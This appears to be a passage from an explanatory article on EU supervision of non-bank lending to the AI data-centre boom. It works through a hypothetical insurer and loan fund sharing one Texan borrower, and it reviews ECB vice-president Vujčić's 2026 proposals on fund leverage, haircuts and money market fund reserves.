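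However, the regulation excludes some deals that resemble securitisations. If a company exists only to run one data centre, repays its debt from the rent, and has given its lenders substantial control over the building and its income, EU law treats the debt as specialised lending. The 5% rule then doesn't apply, even if some of the company's bonds bear losses before others. Bonds backed by rents from many data centres are harder to classify. Two European buyers could therefore own similar data-centre bonds but have different duties.

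In June 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the checks on securitisations and reducing banks' capital requirements for them. The Council agreed its position that December.

### An insurer and a loan fund with the same borrower

Suppose an Italian insurer with €20 billion of assets has lent €100 million to a data-centre company in Texas. The insurer has also put €60 million into a closed-ended loan fund in Luxembourg, for a 15% stake. Investors have put €400 million into the fund in total, and it has borrowed another €600 million from a French bank. The fund has lent out the full €1 billion, including €200 million to the same Texan company.

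All of this is legal. The insurer's direct loan and its share of the fund's loan come to €130 million, well below the €300 million at which the extra charge starts. The fund's leverage is 250%, below the cap of 300%. The loan to Texas is half of the investors' capital, but the 20% limit doesn't apply because the borrower isn't a financial firm.

Suppose the Texan company fails and its lenders get back 40% of their money. The insurer loses €60 million on its own loan. The fund loses €120 million, so the insurer's stake in it falls by €18 million. The insurer's total loss of €78 million is about 0.4% of its assets, which a sound insurer can absorb. The bank loses nothing, since the fund still has €880 million of assets to cover its €600 million debt.

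The default does push the fund over its leverage cap. It has €880 million of assets and only €280 million of investors' capital, a ratio of 314%. The manager has to correct this within an "appropriate period", for example by selling €40 million of loans and repaying part of the bank loan. One fund could probably do so without much difficulty. The cap makes each fund safer in good times, but if 30 funds had lent to similar companies, it might force them all to try to sell similar loans at once, when few buyers wanted them.

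Each supervisor has information about only part of this arrangement:

| Supervisor | What it can see in regular reports | What it can't see there |
|---|---|---|
| Italian insurance supervisor | The insurer's €100 million loan, its stake in the fund, and the fund's investments by type and country | How much the fund has lent to the Texan company |
| Luxembourg fund supervisor | The fund's leverage, main investments and biggest sources of borrowing | The insurer's own loan to the Texan company |
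| ECB, which supervises the French bank | The bank's €600 million loan to the fund | Loans that funds and insurers have made to the Texan company |

The ECB has a database of individual loans of €25,000 or more that banks make to companies, but it doesn't include loans made by funds or insurers. The supervisors could ask each other, or the firms, for the missing details, but they would need a reason to ask about this company, and none of them would have noticed that it appeared in two places.

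Even together, they might not know how much the Texan company owed in total, because most of its lenders could be American. They would also have trouble finding out how many other European investors would lose money if it failed.

### Why an EU authority can't limit the borrower

European financial supervisors have no more power over a data-centre company than over an AI developer, because neither needs a financial licence. The supervisors couldn't limit the data-centre company's borrowing even if it were based in Milan instead of Texas.

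National authorities in the EU can make it more expensive for banks to lend to the AI industry, but they can't target that lending very precisely. They can require banks to hold a "systemic risk buffer", which is extra capital against a danger to the whole financial system. Within their own country, they can apply it to one kind of lending, such as mortgages. For loans outside the EU, the law doesn't let them single out an industry, so a buffer against American data-centre debt would also raise the cost of lending to American farms and hospitals.

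The ECB could instead require an individual bank that had lent too much to data centres to hold more capital. This would protect the bank but might have little effect on the borrower, which could borrow from a fund or an American lender. American investors already provide much of the money for the AI boom.

### Where officials see gaps

Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, has warned that authorities still have limited tools against systemic risk in non-banks, according to *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026). Authorities can build up banks' capital buffers when lending is booming and release them in a downturn so that banks can keep lending, but they can't do this with funds.

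National authorities can limit the leverage of alternative funds that threaten financial stability. In 2022 Ireland's central bank used this power to cap the debt of Irish property funds at 60% of their assets. It could do this because it knew which funds mattered and supervised their managers. With AI debt, an authority would first have to find the relevant funds, and some of their managers would be in other countries. The EU's securities authority can advise a national supervisor to impose a limit but can't impose one itself.

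EU law will give insurance supervisors more powers from 30 January 2027, when member states have to apply a revised version of Solvency II. They will be able to require insurers to plan how they would find cash in a crisis. In exceptional cases, supervisors will also be able to restrict dividends or temporarily stop customers from cashing in life insurance policies.

Data on private credit is also incomplete. Insurers in the European Economic Area had 5.8% of their assets in private credit in mid-2025, up from 3.9% in 2016, according to figures from the EU's insurance authority cited by the ECB. For pension funds the share was 4.4% in 2024. But these figures rely partly on confidential reports, and authorities worldwide don't agree on what counts as private credit. The ECB wants a common definition because investors' exposure may be higher than current figures show. The percentages also don't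 show how much of the money has gone to AI.

Banks' indirect exposure is hard to measure for a similar reason. Euro area banks lend little directly to private credit funds, but they also lend to companies that the funds finance, and the funds' investors may have borrowed from banks too. In the example, the fund's assets would have to fall by more than 40% before the French bank lost money on its loan. If the bank had also lent €100 million to the Texan company, it would lose €60 million on that loan while the fund was getting into trouble.

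Non-banks also lend to banks. Euro area banks as a whole owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, and much of this funding is short-term. A fund that suddenly needs cash may withdraw its deposits or stop lending to banks overnight. About 10% of non-bank lenders provide more than 80% of the funding that banks get from non-banks through repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities. Banks might struggle to replace the biggest of these lenders quickly.

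In a joint report in February 2026, the ECB and the ESRB found these connections significant but not an "acute" danger, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*. The risks were concentrated in a few large banks, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported, and the system's stability depends on how well those banks can absorb losses. The concentration is partly reassuring because the ECB can order those banks to hold more capital.

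The ECB's test of private credit also suggests that there is time to fill the gaps. The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit markets worldwide and found limited direct losses at euro area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times. It expected insurers and pension funds to lose more if the trouble spread to riskier bonds and shares. The result will become less reassuring if these institutions keep buying private credit, because their losses depend on how much they hold.

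### What Vujčić proposed in November

The ECB has asked for stronger rules on non-banks for some time. In November 2025 Luis de Guindos, then its vice-president, urged "strengthening the macro-prudential framework for the non-bank sector", according to Insurance Journal (2025). In May 2026 the ECB and the euro area's national central banks published a report asking the EU to put internationally agreed reforms into law and give authorities more tools, according to A&O Shearman's *Eurosystem report on strengthening the macroprudential framework for NBFI* (2026). They also asked for better data sharing and closer coordination across borders, according to MLex's *Non-bank finance risks highlight need for better data sharing, tools, ECB says* (2026).

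Vujčić took up the subject on 16 November in a speech to financiers in Frankfurt, the ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). To reduce the danger of forced sales if investors lost faith in AI, he wanted changes for several kinds of fund, as quoted in Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). The ECB can't impose any of them on funds, so other authorities would have to act:

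| Proposal | Who would act, and with what power | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match a fund's withdrawal terms to how quickly it can sell its assets | Fund managers and national supervisors, under existing law; stricter common rules would need new legislation | Since April, managers of most open-ended funds have had to choose at least two tools for handling heavy withdrawals |
| Larger cash reserves for money market funds, and reserves they can use more easily in a crisis | Parliament and the Council, if the Commission proposes a change to the 2017 regulation on these funds | In May the Commission decided not to propose higher minimums for now |
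| Limits on hedge funds' leverage | National supervisors, with the power that Ireland used for property funds | Vujčić asked authorities to consider limits but gave no figure |
| Minimum margins or "haircuts" when hedge funds borrow against securities | Parliament and the Council, through new legislation | An idea for consideration |

A haircut is the difference between the value of the securities a borrower pledges and the amount it can borrow. With a haircut of 2%, a hedge fund that pledges €100 million of government bonds can borrow €98 million, so it needs only €2 million of its own. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the fund loses half of that €2 million. A minimum haircut of 5% would make the fund put in €5 million, so it could survive a much larger fall. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards* that Vujčić was worried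 about this kind of trading in government bonds.

A minimum haircut would work best if the UK and the US adopted it too, because many hedge funds that trade European bonds have managers outside the EU and could borrow from a bank elsewhere. The EU could still apply the rule to its own banks whenever they lent to a hedge fund, wherever the fund was based.

None of these proposals would have stopped the Luxembourg fund from lending half of its investors' capital to one company. It isn't a hedge fund or a money market fund, and its investors can't withdraw early. The proposals mainly address what happens after AI assets lose value, when funds facing withdrawals or carrying large debts have to sell. That is a sensible priority, since forced sales can harm people who never invested in AI. But limiting concentrated lending would need a separate change, such as extending the directive's 20% limit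 to ordinary companies.

Two days after the speech, the ECB published its November review, which called for a macroprudential approach in all rules for non-banks to protect market liquidity during stress. System-wide protections were less developed for non-banks than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). On 2 December Vujčić still described non-banks as the weaker part of the system, and the ECB wanted to keep banks' existing capital buffers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026).

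### The Commission's slower review

The Commission would have to propose most of the new laws the ECB wants. In 2024 it asked for views on whether the EU's macroprudential policies for non-banks were adequate. The ESRB replied that November with a paper arguing for a system-wide approach. In 2026 the ECB was still asking for much the same approach.

In May 2026 the Commission reported on money market funds, which many companies use as a substitute for a bank account. Under the 2017 regulation, some of these funds must hold at least 15% of their assets in a form they can turn into cash within a week, and others at least 30%. The Commission advised managers to stay well above these minimums but did not propose to raise them. A fund can therefore use more of its reserves in a crisis without breaking the rules, but supervisors have less power over a manager who ignores the advice than they would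 under a higher minimum.

In December 2025 the Commission had also proposed closer integration of the EU's capital markets and their supervision. The plan would give the EU's securities authority a bigger role in coordinating supervision of large fund groups, but national authorities would still supervise them directly. Better coordination could help the Italian and Luxembourg supervisors in the example notice that their lenders share a borrower, but it would not give anyone a new power to limit lending to that borrower.

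Some work doesn't have to wait for legislation. The ESRB is giving priority to stress tests of the whole financial system, according to Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025). Such a test could assume that AI debt loses 40% of its value and then follow the losses from funds to insurers and banks. Its results would depend on the quality of the data. From April 2027, the revised directive's new reporting rules will require fund managers to give supervisors fuller reports.

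### Whether tighter rules would hurt new firms

European governments want funds and other non-banks to provide more money to businesses. Morningstar reports that policymakers see too little investment in risky new firms as a main reason Europe has fallen behind the United States and China in technology. A start-up with no profits and no collateral usually can't get a bank loan. If new rules make funds more cautious or more expensive to run, some of these firms may get no funding.

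"My key message today is that Europe needs more market-based finance," Vujčić told the financiers, but he added that a bigger role for non-banks "must go hand in hand with stronger systemwide safeguards." The argument for expanding the market and strengthening safeguards at the same time is that rules are easier to introduce while a market is small. Investors who lose money in a crisis may also avoid European funds for years, which would hurt start-ups more than a modest safety rule would.

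His reply is convincing for most of his proposals. A venture capital fund that buys shares in start-ups normally has little debt and doesn't allow early withdrawals, so limits on hedge funds and better withdrawal terms would hardly affect it. Hedge funds that trade government bonds with borrowed money also do little for a new software company in Lisbon.

The objection is stronger for money market funds, which buy short-term debt from banks and large companies. If a €10 billion fund had to keep 40% of its assets easily available instead of 30%, it would need to move up to €1 billion out of longer loans to these borrowers. The objection would also apply to a tighter leverage cap on loan funds. The present cap treats a loan to a battery maker in Sweden the same as one to a data centre in Texas, so lowering it could reduce lending to both.

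The EU is relaxing some rules for lenders while the ECB asks for new ones. Lower capital charges on securitisations should encourage insurers to buy more of them, which could free up banks to lend to European businesses. The same change will also reduce the capital that insurers must hold against American data-centre securitisations. It takes effect on 30 January 2027, but there is not yet a draft law for the minimum haircuts that Vujčić suggested.
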